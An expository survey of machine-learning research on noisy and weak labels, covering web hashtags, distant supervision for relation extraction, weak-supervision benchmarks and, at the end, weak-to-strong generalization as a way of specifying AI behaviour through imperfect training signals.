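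With enough data, a model still learns to rank the classes correctly, but its probabilities stay wrong. If half the labels in a ten-class dataset are random errors, the best output for an obvious picture of a dog is 0.5 for "dog", which picks the right class even though the true probability is close to 1.

Contrastive training tolerates even more random error. Let r be how many times more often than chance an image and a caption occur together, so that their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is ln r. If we shuffle a share p of the captions among the images, r becomes (1 − p)r + p. For any p below 1, this narrows the gap between two captions' values of r but keeps their order. In the earlier hashtag example, shuffling half the tags would lower the PMI of #dog with a dog photograph from 2.27 to 1.67 and leave #love at 0.

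Class-dependent errors do more harm. For two classes with error rates a and b, both below one half, Priebe and colleagues cite a 1992 result by Lugosi. The model's error rate can be as much as

1 + 2|a − b| / (1 − 2 max(a, b))

times that of the best possible classifier. With error rates of 40% and 10%, the factor is 4. Pictures that clearly belong to one class still come out right, because the right label keeps its majority. The damage falls on ambiguous pictures, where the uneven errors tip the balance.

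### A hundred random labels for each clean one

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested the limit on MNIST's handwritten digits. For every clean label, they added 100 labels drawn at random from the ten digits. A random draw is right one time in ten, so a picture of a 7 had on average 11 correct labels and 10 labels for each of the other digits. About 89% of the labels were wrong, just under the 90% limit. A small image network trained on this data classified 91% of the clean test digits correctly.

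With 100 random labels for every clean one, an ideal model would give the right digit a probability of only 11/101, or 10.9%, and each of the others 9.9%. Detecting such a small lead takes a lot of data. A model that simply counted the labels on pictures it could not tell apart would need about 8,500 labels, 84 of them clean, before the right digit led any particular wrong digit by two standard deviations. With α random labels per clean one, the same calculation gives 4(1 + α/5) clean labels, so the number of clean labels needed grows roughly in proportion to α.

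Rolnick and colleagues measured a slightly steeper rise. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. They suggest that the effects of random labels largely cancel out because each training step averages the adjustments from a batch of examples, and random labels push the weights in less consistent directions than clean ones do. Consistent with this, larger batches made training more robust.

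Two of their other experiments are closer to the web. In one, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, they made some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong digit was nearly as common as the right one. In the other, they took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and added randomly labelled pictures from a similar collection with different classes. Accuracy fell about half as much as when they added mislabelled pictures from CIFAR-10 itself.

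In all these experiments, the number of clean labels stayed the same while the noise grew. When errors replace clean labels, the training data also loses information, and Rolnick and colleagues found that reducing the number of clean examples did more damage than adding noisy ones.

### When more data confirms the wrong name

Suppose people tag 60% of alpaca photographs "#llama" and the other 40% "#alpaca". A classifier that fits these labels as well as possible will give "llama" a probability of 0.6 when shown an alpaca. If the wrong labels were instead spread evenly over nine other animals, each would get less than 7%, and "alpaca" would be the most probable label by a wide margin.

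In a small sample, the correct tag, "#alpaca", might be ahead by luck. With 11 photographs, "#llama" has the majority about 75% of the time. With 101 photographs this rises to 98%, and with 1,001 it is practically certain. More data makes the model's estimate of what people post more accurate, so the model is less likely to learn the correct tag by luck.

Errors that depend on the individual picture can produce the same result even when the overall error rate looks low. Suppose 30% of Civic photographs are side views, and car sellers label 60% of those as Accords but only 5% of the rest. Only 21.5% of the Civic's labels are wrong, but a model with enough data would still label a Civic as an Accord whenever the photograph showed it from the side.

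### Pretraining on billions of hashtags

Mahajan and colleagues at Facebook trained image networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram pictures (*Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, 2018). Nobody checked the tags by hand. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, their best model chose the right one of 1,000 categories for 85.4% of test pictures, compared with 79.8% for a model trained on ImageNet alone.

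That model used 940 million of the 3.5 billion pictures, with about 1,500 hashtags chosen to match ImageNet's categories. With a simple classifier on frozen representations, 940 million pictures with matched tags gave 83.3% on ImageNet, and 3.5 billion pictures with a general vocabulary of 17,000 tags gave 83.6%. Matching the labels more closely to the target helped almost as much as using nearly four times as many pictures. On a larger test with 9,000 categories, which the matched tags no longer fitted, the 17,000-tag vocabulary was ahead by about 7 percentage points.

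Mahajan and colleagues tested how much wrong tags matter by replacing some hashtags with others drawn at random in proportion to their overall frequency. Replacing 10% lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about 2. They kept the representations frozen for this test because fine-tuning the whole network might have hidden the damage. They attribute the robustness to underfitting, meaning the networks were too small to fit billions of pictures closely.

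They conclude that label noise may be a limited problem at this scale. The experiment supports this for random errors. The survival condition also predicts little harm from these, because a random replacement is rarely any particular one of the 17,000 tags. The experiment doesn't test errors that come from shared habits, such as tagging a photograph with the camera's name, because every model in the comparison learned from data that already contained an unknown number of them.

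Hashtags, like most captions, also leave out where things are in the image. On a test of locating points on people's bodies, a network pretrained on Instagram scored 65.3, while one pretrained on ImageNet scored 67.0. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that training to predict hashtags makes networks better at recognizing things but worse at locating them.

Four years later, Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, used 3.6 billion pictures and about 27,000 hashtags. Their best fine-tuned model reached 88.6% on ImageNet. They also compared hashtag training with SEER, which learned from 1 billion Instagram pictures without tags. When both used the same type of network and were fine-tuned on only 1% of ImageNet's labels, the hashtag model scored 79.2% and SEER 57.5%. The hashtag model had seen more pictures, but a gap this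 large suggests that the tags carried a lot of useful information despite their faults.

Correcting for how common each label is also helps, as it does with captions. The best hashtag model scored 65.1% zero-shot on ImageNet. When Singh and colleagues adjusted its outputs so that it predicted all of ImageNet's categories about equally often, accuracy rose to 75.3%. The adjustment used the test pictures but not their labels, and it didn't require cleaner tags.

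### Real web errors under controlled conditions

Random replacement is easy to control but unlike the mistakes people make. Jiang and colleagues built datasets in which they could vary the share of real web errors. They started from two clean collections, Mini-ImageNet (100 everyday categories) and Stanford Cars (196 models of car), and then:

1. They searched Google Images for each category, mostly with text queries and sometimes with an example picture.
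2. They removed near-copies of the test pictures.
3. They had three to five people judge whether each picture's label was correct. This took about 800,000 judgements of 212,588 images, and the judges were unanimous on 89% of them.
4. They replaced some of the clean pictures with wrongly labelled web pictures and kept the label. The ten versions had 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80% wrong labels.

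The comparison versions with random errors kept the original pictures but changed their labels. The table gives accuracy on clean test pictures, averaged over the ten noise levels. Networks trained "from scratch" started with random weights, and the others had been pretrained on ImageNet.

| Dataset and training | Random errors | Web errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% |
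| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained | 70.0% | 82.4% |

Web errors did less harm in three of the four cases, and in the fourth the difference is within the margin of error. The contrast was greatest for cars from scratch:

| Share of wrong labels | Random errors | Web errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.5% | 90.8% |
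| 20% | 69.9% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 14.6% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 3.1% | 43.3% |

With 196 classes, the right label should remain the most common one at random error rates up to 99.5%, yet a rate of 50% left the model almost useless. The 99.5% limit assumes unlimited data, and Stanford Cars has only 8,144 training pictures, about 42 per class. At a 50% error rate, about 21 of those have the right label. A pretrained network, which already had useful visual features, reached 58.8% accuracy on the same data.

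But the web errors were harder to correct. Jiang and colleagues designed a training method called MentorMix, which gives more weight to examples whose labels the network already rates as likely, and blends pairs of pictures and their labels. For networks trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet with half the labels wrong, MentorMix made the dataset with random errors the better one to learn from, raising accuracy from 52.9% to 69.2% with random errors but only from 60.9% to 63.3% with web errors.

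Stopping training early also helped less with web errors, because accuracy fell less after its peak. Networks often learn general patterns first and memorise individual wrong labels later, and *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that this happens in a simple two-layer network. Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern with random errors. On Mini-ImageNet with 60% random errors, a pretrained network's accuracy peaked at 80.5% and ended at 40.9%. With web errors, it fell from a peak of 78.6% to 70.3%, and the drop on Stanford Cars was close to zero.

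### Why were web errors milder but harder to remove?

Jiang and colleagues suggest that mislabelled web pictures resemble correctly labelled ones. Many pictures wrongly labelled "ladybug", for example, show a fly or another insect, so the network still learns something from them about how insects look. This would also explain why the errors are hard to remove, because MentorMix looks for implausible labels and "ladybug" is a fairly plausible label for a small insect.

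Another possible explanation is how the datasets were built. In the random version, some real ladybugs are labelled "hotdog", which teaches the network the wrong name for things that appear in the test. In the web version, the remaining pictures of ladybugs keep their correct label, and the wrong pictures mostly show things outside the 100 categories. Ladybugs are therefore still usually labelled "ladybug", even when 80% of the pictures with that label show something else.

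Rolnick and colleagues' experiment with outside pictures supports this second explanation. The pictures had random labels, so resemblance to the right class couldn't have helped, yet they did only half the damage. The evidence for resemblance is weaker, since wrong labels that favoured easily confused digits did only slightly less harm than those that favoured random digits. Both explanations may be right, and Jiang and colleagues' data can't separate them. That would require adding outside pictures that don't resemble the class and comparing the results.

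A third possibility is that web pictures look different from the original photographs, so the network learns to treat them separately. Jiang and colleagues largely ruled this out by building a version of the dataset entirely from web pictures, some labelled correctly and some incorrectly, which gave similar results.

If the second explanation is even partly right, these reassuring results don't extend to the alpaca example. Jiang and colleagues mostly added wrong pictures to a class and seldom mislabeled the pictures that belonged there. A wrong label can become the most common one for a class only if the class's own pictures are mislabeled.

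### Noise in large-scale pretraining

In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) mixed random tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) into the training text of small GPT-2 models. With 20% noise, the loss on clean text rose by only about 1%. Their explanation is that gibberish never resembles real text, so learning to predict one hardly interferes with learning to predict the other. But lower loss didn't always mean better performance on other tasks. When the noise came from a narrow range of tokens, the model had a lower loss than with ordinary random noise, but its average accuracy on four classification tasks was more than a percentage point lower.

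Noise can also make training fail. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens into the training text of models with up to 5.2 billion parameters and counted how often the loss shot up and stayed up. This happened more often when the random tokens were drawn from a small set than from the whole vocabulary, which may be why Ru and colleagues had no failures. Deeper models also failed more often. A 35-layer model failed in 15% of runs with only 5% noise, while no model failed on clean text. The models lacked a common safeguard against unstable training, so these rates may not apply to other models, but they show that a larger model is not always more robust.

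*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) makes the strongest claim for leaving bad data in. It compared models trained on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with models trained on five filtered versions. Small models learned more from filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters, trained for long enough, did best with no filter. These larger models even gained from extra web pages whose words were in random order, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

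These results apply when data is scarce and computing power is plentiful. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, training without the filter might start to give better results at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Below that, a filter helps because less of the training is wasted on poor pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that filtering by resemblance to a high-quality collection, as OpenAI did for GPT-3, improves results on later tasks without necessarily making the model better at predicting that collection.

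Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that the exception is false text that looks just like good text. They found little of it in Common Crawl. But they measured success mainly by how well models predict text from other collections. Those collections might repeat a widespread false belief, so a model that had learned it could still score well.

For images, the effect of noisy labels depends on how the model is trained after pretraining. In *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) mislabeled 5% to 30% of ImageNet and of two caption collections. A little noise could improve results on test pictures similar to the training data, but even 5% worsened results on pictures of a different kind. In *Good Enough?* (2025), a study of models that outline organs in medical images, poor labels hurt results on the original dataset but hardly mattered after further training on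 clean labels. These findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues adjusted only a small part of each pretrained model, whereas the medical study continued training from the pretrained weights, so training on clean labels could undo more of the damage.

### When is "noise" the right word?

Wrong labels are well described as noise when the right label is still the most common one for each kind of input the model can distinguish. A trainer can then expect improvement from more data, larger batches or less weight on implausible labels. When people consistently post a different label, the labels are better understood as correct answers to another question, such as "What do people call this animal?" or "Which tag will get this picture seen?"

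A second, independent sample of posts helps to tell the two apart. If it disagrees with clean labels on the same kinds of pictures and in the same direction as the first, the cause is a habit. To check for this, a trainer could group pictures that the model represents as similar, have people label a few from each group for the intended target, and compare each group's most common answer with its most common web label. An average error rate for the whole dataset would not reveal the problem with the side views of the Civic.

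Whether wrong labels wash out also depends on what the model is meant to recognise. The tag "iphone" is noise for recognising food, as long as people attach it equally to all kinds of pictures, but it is useful for identifying the camera. Singh and colleagues found that their model predicted #football more often for pictures of men and #makeup more often for pictures of women. If those predictions reflect what people post, training on another billion pictures would only make the model's estimate of the association more precise.

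## What did people find when they checked automatically made labels?

People have to label some of the data by hand to find out whether web labels differ from the intended target randomly or systematically. Trainers often skip this because they chose automatic labels to avoid hand labelling. Distant supervision is an exception. Several research groups have relabelled parts of the same dataset by hand, so we know more about its errors than about those of most web labels.

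### How distant supervision makes its labels

Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009), in *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, used the Freebase database to label sentences. A standard hand-labelled collection at the time had fewer than 17,000 examples of relations. Freebase had 116 million, taken from Wikipedia's tables, specialist databases and volunteers' edits. The researchers kept 102 of the largest relations, such as a person's birthplace or a film's director, with 1.8 million recorded facts. Their program then worked in four steps:

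1. Find the names of people, places and organisations in the sentences of 800,000 Wikipedia articles.
2. If Freebase lists a relation between two names in a sentence, record features of that sentence, such as the words between the names, as evidence for the relation.
3. Pool the features from all the sentences that mention the same pair.
4. Train a classifier to predict the relation from the pooled features, using random pairs that Freebase doesn't connect as examples of "no relation".

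Freebase records that Virginia contains Richmond and that France contains Nantes. The phrase "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" is a useful example, because similar wording in "Vienna, the capital of Austria" shows that Austria contains Vienna. "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France" gets the same label, although its wording does little to help recognise the relation elsewhere. Mintz and colleagues relied on the amount of data to solve this, since a classifier trained on enough sentences can learn to give unhelpful wording little weight.

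The program extracted 10,000 facts that were not in Freebase, with a *precision* of 67.6%, meaning that about two thirds were correct. People also checked samples from its 1,000 most confident predictions for each of the ten most common relations. They found that 91% of the birthplaces were correct, but only 42% of the county seats were.

Mintz and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because its sentences tend to state facts that news reports leave out, an omission that is another example of reporting bias. But NYT10, the most popular dataset in later research, matches Freebase with *New York Times* articles.

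### What if only one sentence has to be right?

Later researchers replaced the original assumption with a weaker one, that at least one of the sentences naming a pair expresses the relation. They group these sentences into a "bag" with a single label. During training, a model can pick the sentence that fits the label best, or give it more weight than the others. The sentence about the Edict of Nantes then doesn't harm training as long as another sentence in the bag states that Nantes is in France.

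This depends on having several sentences to choose from. If each sentence has a probability s of expressing the relation, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n sentences does so is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s = 0.3, this is 97% for ten sentences but only 51% for two. NYT10's training set has 522,611 sentences for 281,270 pairs, an average of fewer than two per pair.

In *Uncover the Ground-Truth Relations in Distant Supervision*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) checked the weaker assumption by relabelling all 1,762 pairs in the NYT10 test set that had a relation in Freebase. Of the 1,953 labels on these pairs, 708 (36%) were wrong, and choosing the best sentence can't correct a label that no sentence supports. The researchers also added 804 missing labels.

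### How accurate are the NYT10 labels?

In *Manual Evaluation Matters*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2021) did a larger audit of the same test set, covering 9,744 sentences. These included every sentence with a relation label, plus the 5,000 "no relation" sentences that a BERT model scored as most likely to express one. Four annotators read each sentence without seeing the automatic label, and a relation counted if more than half of them chose it.

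The annotators found 3,899 facts in these sentences. Freebase supplied about 1,900 facts, of which about 1,300 were right, and missed about 2,600 others. The automatic labels therefore had a *precision* (the share of supplied facts that were right) of 69.1% and a *recall* (the share of true facts that were supplied) of 33.9%. Only 47.1% of the pairs had correct labels.

These percentages don't apply to the whole test set, because Gao and colleagues deliberately chose some sentences where they expected missing labels. Most of the 172,448 sentences in the whole set are labelled "no relation", and most of those labels are probably right. In *Active Testing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) checked 400 random pairs and found 35 that had a relation but were labelled as having none. If that rate of about 9% holds across all 96,678 pairs in the test set, pairs with a missing label outnumber pairs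 with any relation label by more than four to one.

The main cause is that the database is incomplete. Li and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that Freebase had no birthplace for over 70% of the people in it. A sentence stating where one of those people without a recorded birthplace was born would therefore be labeled "no relation".

### Automatic tests can choose the wrong model

Most researchers used automatic labels both to train and to test their models. Gao and colleagues compared test scores on the automatic labels with scores on the human labels. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 100.

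| Model | Automatic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on single sentences | 51.6 | 62.9 |
| RESIDE, which also uses the types of the two entities | 40.5 | 43.3 |
| RL-DSRE, which learns to discard bad training examples | 39.5 | 55.9 |
| PCNN with attention, which gives some sentences more weight | 39.1 | 56.5 |
| BGWA, which gives some words and sentences more weight | 37.4 | 54.0 |

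The two columns cover different numbers of sentences, so the models' ranking is more informative than their scores. RESIDE ranked second on the automatic labels and last on the human ones. Gao and colleagues suspect that it had learned to predict relations from entity types, such as person and city.

Errors in an automatic test can make a model look worse or better than it is. Li and colleagues looked at the 300 most confident predictions of a PCNN with attention. The automatic labels marked 69% of them as correct, but people judged 91% to be correct. The model had found true facts that Freebase lacked, so the test counted them as mistakes.

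The opposite error inflated BERT's scores. When Gao and colleagues compared BERT with a PCNN on the same pairs, BERT's most confident predictions scored much higher than the PCNN's by the automatic labels but lower by the human ones. Many of these BERT predictions were facts that Freebase contained but the text did not support.

Checking a small number of well-chosen pairs can correct part of the error. Checking a prediction that has probability p of being right changes the estimated precision by an average amount proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Li and colleagues therefore had people check the most uncertain predictions first. They started with some pairs already checked, and after 100 more checks, they estimated the precision of the 300 predictions at 83.4%, much closer to the human figure of 91%.

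### Recalling the database instead of reading

BERT's errors follow from the way distant supervision assigns labels. The program looks up the two names and ignores the rest of the sentence. If e is the pair of names and w is the other words, then for a model that knows what the database contains,

P(label | e, w) = P(label | e)

The model is meant to predict whether a sentence states a relation between two names, but it is implicitly trained to predict whether Freebase connects them. Reading the words therefore lowers its loss only on pairs it doesn't recognise.

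In an example from Gao and colleagues, BERT was given a sentence saying that the writer Arthur Schnitzler wrote a story set in Vienna, and it predicted the relation "place of birth". Schnitzler was born in Vienna, so a test based on Freebase would count the prediction as correct, but the sentence doesn't say where he was born. Gao and colleagues found that most of BERT's confident errors were of this kind. BERT may be especially prone to them because it had already learned many facts during pretraining.

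To test this explanation, they trained a version of BERT with the names hidden. Its most confident predictions were more precise than those of ordinary BERT, as we would expect if the names had been misleading the model. But ordinary BERT did better as the two models made more predictions, since names can also be useful evidence.

Gao and colleagues also changed the list of relations, which had separate relations for the capitals of regions in different countries, including one for US states. They merged 12 of these into one, combined some others and deleted a few, which reduced the list from 53 to 25. On the automatic labels, the F1 score of a PCNN with attention then fell from 40.2 to 39.1, and a simpler version's score fell from 38.6 to 35.8, even though having fewer options should make the task easier. They suspect that models had been choosing the US relation whenever a sentence contained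 the name of a state. The drop fits this explanation, but other changes to the dataset may have contributed.

Models can take the same shortcut with other datasets. *Rethinking Relation Extraction* (2025) reports that models can often predict a relation from the names alone, and that large language models may rely on memorized facts even when the text contradicts them. The paper presents a test that replaces the names so that models can't rely on them.

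A model still needs some outside knowledge. *Relation Extraction or Pattern Matching?* (2025) discusses a sentence about a man named Gross who "was sent to Cuba as a spy". The correct label was that he had lived in Cuba, but a model trained on *New York Times* data predicted no relation. Human annotators also use background knowledge when they label such sentences, so even clean labels leave some doubt about how much a reader should infer.

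General-purpose language models have since overtaken models trained only on Freebase labels. Rathore, Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Distantly Supervised Models with In Context Learning*, tested both kinds on human-labelled NYT10 sentences. The two best models trained on Freebase labels had F1 scores of 42 and 43, compared with 56 for GPT-4o without examples. The Freebase labels were still useful, because one of the models trained on them included the right relation among its top five guesses about 85% of the time. When Rathore and colleagues used this model to shortlist relations and find a training sentence for each, GPT-4o's score rose to 63.

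### The wrong mix of labels

Automatic labels can also skew how often a model predicts each relation. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Looking Beyond Label Noise* using KBP, a dataset with Freebase labels for training and human labels for testing. "No relation" made up 74.3% of the training labels but 85.7% of the test labels. One neural network predicted it for 75.7% of the test sentences, close to the training figure.

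To separate this effect from that of wrong labels, Ye and colleagues used TACRED, a dataset with human labels. They drew five training sets of about 10,000 sentences each, varying only how often each relation appeared. As these frequencies moved further from those in the test set, the scores of all three models fell steadily. The neural networks' scores dropped more than those of an older type of model based on hand-designed features, and eventually fell below them.

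If we know how common each relation r is in the test, we can correct the model's scores without retraining it:

new score(r) = old score(r) + ln(share of r in the test) − ln(share of r in training)

The scores are the numbers the model turns into probabilities. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if sentences expressing a given relation look the same in both datasets. On KBP, it adds ln(0.857/0.743), or 0.14, to the score for "no relation". The combined share of all other relations falls from 25.7% to 14.3%, so their scores drop by 0.59 on average. If a model gives "no relation" and a typical other relation a 50% probability each, the correction raises the probability of "no relation" to about 67%.

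This correction, applied after training, raised F1 scores on KBP by 0.2 to 3.2 points. Ye and colleagues also tried a version that builds the training frequencies into the model from the start of training and swaps in the test frequencies afterwards. This raised one model's score on KBP from 31.6 to 38.8. Neither version made much difference on TACRED, where the training and test frequencies already matched. Singh and colleagues used the same idea to improve the hashtag model described earlier, by adjusting how often it predicted each category.

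The evidence from KBP is weaker than the percentages suggest because the test set has only 289 sentences, and Ye and colleagues used a fifth of these to estimate the true label frequencies. The correction also can't repair individual wrong labels. Still, the TACRED experiment shows that correct labels can produce a poor model if their frequencies are wrong.

### How closely do models follow their labels?

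*NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared several sources of labels for the same 5,885 news sentences. The task was to find names and classify them as people, places, organisations or other things. The first column of scores compares each set of training labels with clean labels, and the second shows how a model trained on that set performed on a clean test.

| Source of labels | Labels (F1) | Trained model (F1) |
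|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 100 | 94.0 |
| Experts | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Databases and lists of names | 68.7 | 70.8 |
| Crowd workers, by majority vote | 63.4 | 70.5 |
| Hand-written rules and other models | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.4 | 62.6 |

Models trained on the poorer labels did somewhat better than the labels themselves, but none came close to the model trained on clean labels. About two thirds of the errors in the database labels were names the databases had missed, and a model trained on these labels learns to miss similar names.

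Merdjanovska and colleagues also simulated errors with the same pattern of confusion between classes, but placed them at random. The model trained on simulated database errors scored 74.5, while the one trained on real database errors scored 70.8. Jiang and colleagues found that real web errors did less harm to image models than random ones, which seems to conflict with this result. But they mostly added unrelated pictures to a class, whereas here the names had the wrong labels.

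### Are a few clean labels better than many weak ones?

Researchers have developed elaborate methods for learning from weak labels, such as giving less weight to suspicious examples or having a model correct its own training data. They usually also keep some clean *validation* examples to choose settings and decide when to stop training. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) asked whether it would be better to train on those clean examples directly.

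They tested five methods on eight English datasets, covering topics, film and business reviews, types of question, relations and names. Most of the weak labels came from simple rules, such as keywords. All the methods started from the same pretrained language model, RoBERTa. The main findings were:

- Without clean validation examples, none of the methods did appreciably better than the weak labels. Choosing the settings with weakly labelled examples worked no better than choosing them at random.
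- With fewer than five clean examples per class, COSINE, one of the best methods, beat training on the clean examples alone.
- On most of the classification datasets, training directly on 10 to 20 clean examples per class was enough to beat COSINE. For finding names, it took 50 sentences on one dataset and 400 on the other.
- Training on the weak labels first and then on the clean ones worked about as well as more elaborate methods. But with 50 clean examples per class, or 500 sentences for names, the weak labels added less than one percentage point on six of the eight datasets.

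Zhu and colleagues also varied how often the clean labels agreed with the weak ones. In the second stage of training, results were best when around 50% agreed and fell sharply when more than 70% did. A clean label that matches the weak one can reinforce whatever the model has already learned, while one that contradicts the weak label shows where the weak labels differ from the intended target.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, argue that these datasets were too easy, with few classes and little need for expert knowledge. They repeated the comparison and measured the *crossover point*, the number of clean labels at which training on clean labels alone catches up with the better of two alternatives, using weak labels alone or weak labels followed by clean ones. On four of six older datasets, the crossover came at fewer than 200 labels, which supports the earlier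 result. On new tasks, it came much later:

- For Banking77, which sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types, and Amazon31, which sorts product reviews into 31 categories, it was above 1,000 labels.
- For a set of clauses from websites' terms of service, weak labels still helped after the researchers had used all 200 clean labels.
- For ChemProt, a dataset about how chemicals affect proteins, better rules raised the crossover from 800 to about 1,600. A doctoral student in neuroscience advised on the new rules, whose precision was 63%, up from 55%.
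- Rules written for English requests to voice assistants also worked in Chinese and Japanese after machine translation, with crossovers above 1,000.

The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, partly because Zhu and colleagues count clean labels per class while Zhang and colleagues count the total. For Banking77, 1,000 labels is about 13 per class, within the range of 10 to 20 that Zhu and colleagues found. The difference in counting doesn't explain ChemProt, where the crossover of 1,600 labels across ten classes is 160 per class.

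The two studies also emphasise different comparisons. Zhu and colleagues' best-known result compares training on weak labels, with clean labels used for tuning, to training on clean labels alone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, combining weak labels with clean ones could give better results. Weak labels can therefore be a useful starting point even if they are a poor substitute for clean ones.

The crossover point doesn't show how much the weak labels help, either. Zhang and colleagues' figures for ChemProt with the better rules show the benefit shrinking long before it disappears:

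| Clean labels | Accuracy, clean labels only | Accuracy, weak labels then clean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.4% | 62.5% |
| 200 | 58.5% | 68.5% |
| 401 | 68.4% | 72.6% |
| 803 | 77.3% | 77.8% |
| 1,607 | 81.6% | 82.0% |

A team with 100 clean labels would gain 12 points from the rules, but a team with 800 would gain only half a point, which may not justify writing the rules.

Both studies needed clean labels to get good results from weak ones. Zhang and colleagues used clean labels to decide when to stop training, and also looked at labelled examples while writing their rules (250 for Amazon31, for example). The crossover points don't include these extra examples, so the rules save slightly less labelling than those points suggest.

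Neither study tested captions, hashtags or links, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they left out hyperlinks. Web labels need no rules and are available in far larger numbers, so they may remain useful for pretraining even where a few clean labels would beat hand-written rules. Clean labels are harder to replace when testing a model. *Extracting Dataset Mentions in Forced Displacement and FCV Documents* (2026) describes a project that searches documents about refugees and conflict for mentions of datasets. A large language model checks each automatic label before training, but the final test still uses labels made by people.

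## What follows for specifying how an AI system should behave?

Developers want AI assistants to behave in certain ways, such as answering honestly or finishing a task without cheating. They specify this conduct mostly through training signals, including example answers to imitate, human ratings and automatic rewards. Like web labels, each of these signals stands in for an intended target that the loss formula doesn't contain. The findings about web labels therefore suggest arguments about specification in general, and recent experiments on language models help test them.

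### A training signal specifies whatever best predicts it

This argument has three premises:

1. Training adjusts a model to lower its loss.
2. The developer's intention affects the loss only through the labels or rewards.
3. Where labels consistently differ from the intention, the output with the lowest loss follows the labels.

If these premises hold, a model that fits its training signal more closely will also reproduce more of the labellers' habits. Earlier derivations support the third premise for classifiers and contrastive models, but only for an ideal model with unlimited data. In practice, fine-tuning is short and starts from a model that has already learned a great deal.

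However, a capable model may already represent the intended task, in which case poor labels only have to indicate which task is meant. Someone who knows llamas and alpacas could look at a set of photographs in which many alpacas are tagged "#llama" and still see that the tags were meant to name the species.

### Can a strong model outgrow a weak supervisor?

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They were concerned that people may one day have to supervise models whose work they can't reliably judge. To study the problem early, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor:

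1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the "student", on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

Their measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The "ceiling" is the score of the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied everything its supervisor did, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

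| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but they did worst at predicting people's preferences, the task closest to specifying conduct. Burns and colleagues also added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, it helped to train a chain of increasingly large models, each labelling examples for the next.

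These results don't refute the argument about training signals. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should make the student imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. The students did well partly because training stopped before they had fully learned their supervisors' mistakes.

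More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large one to reproduce from limited data, but human mistakes could be easier, because future models will probably have learned a lot about how people behave. Burns and colleagues list this as a weakness of their comparison. Another weakness is that their students had already seen human-level work on these tasks in pretraining, whereas a model with superhuman abilities may have seen no examples of work at its level.

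### Newer evidence on weak supervisors

Later work has improved the method, often by adding information about which labels are reliable. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) emphasises checking whether the strong model can already answer correctly before relying on the weak label. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak supervisors whose training data differ from the student's, and learns how to weight them. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without information about which one was best. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports nearly closing the gap by learning when to trust the weak teacher.

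Theoretical work is more cautious. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student trained to predict quantities outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. For classification, it finds that the teacher must be fairly accurate and that training for too long makes the student overfit the teacher's labels. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) shows that the student can fail to improve on the teacher when the teacher and the unlabelled data share a systematic bias, and proposes a remedy. *Trust Functions* also cites theoretical work in which students inherit systematic errors unless the structure of the data allows them to correct these.

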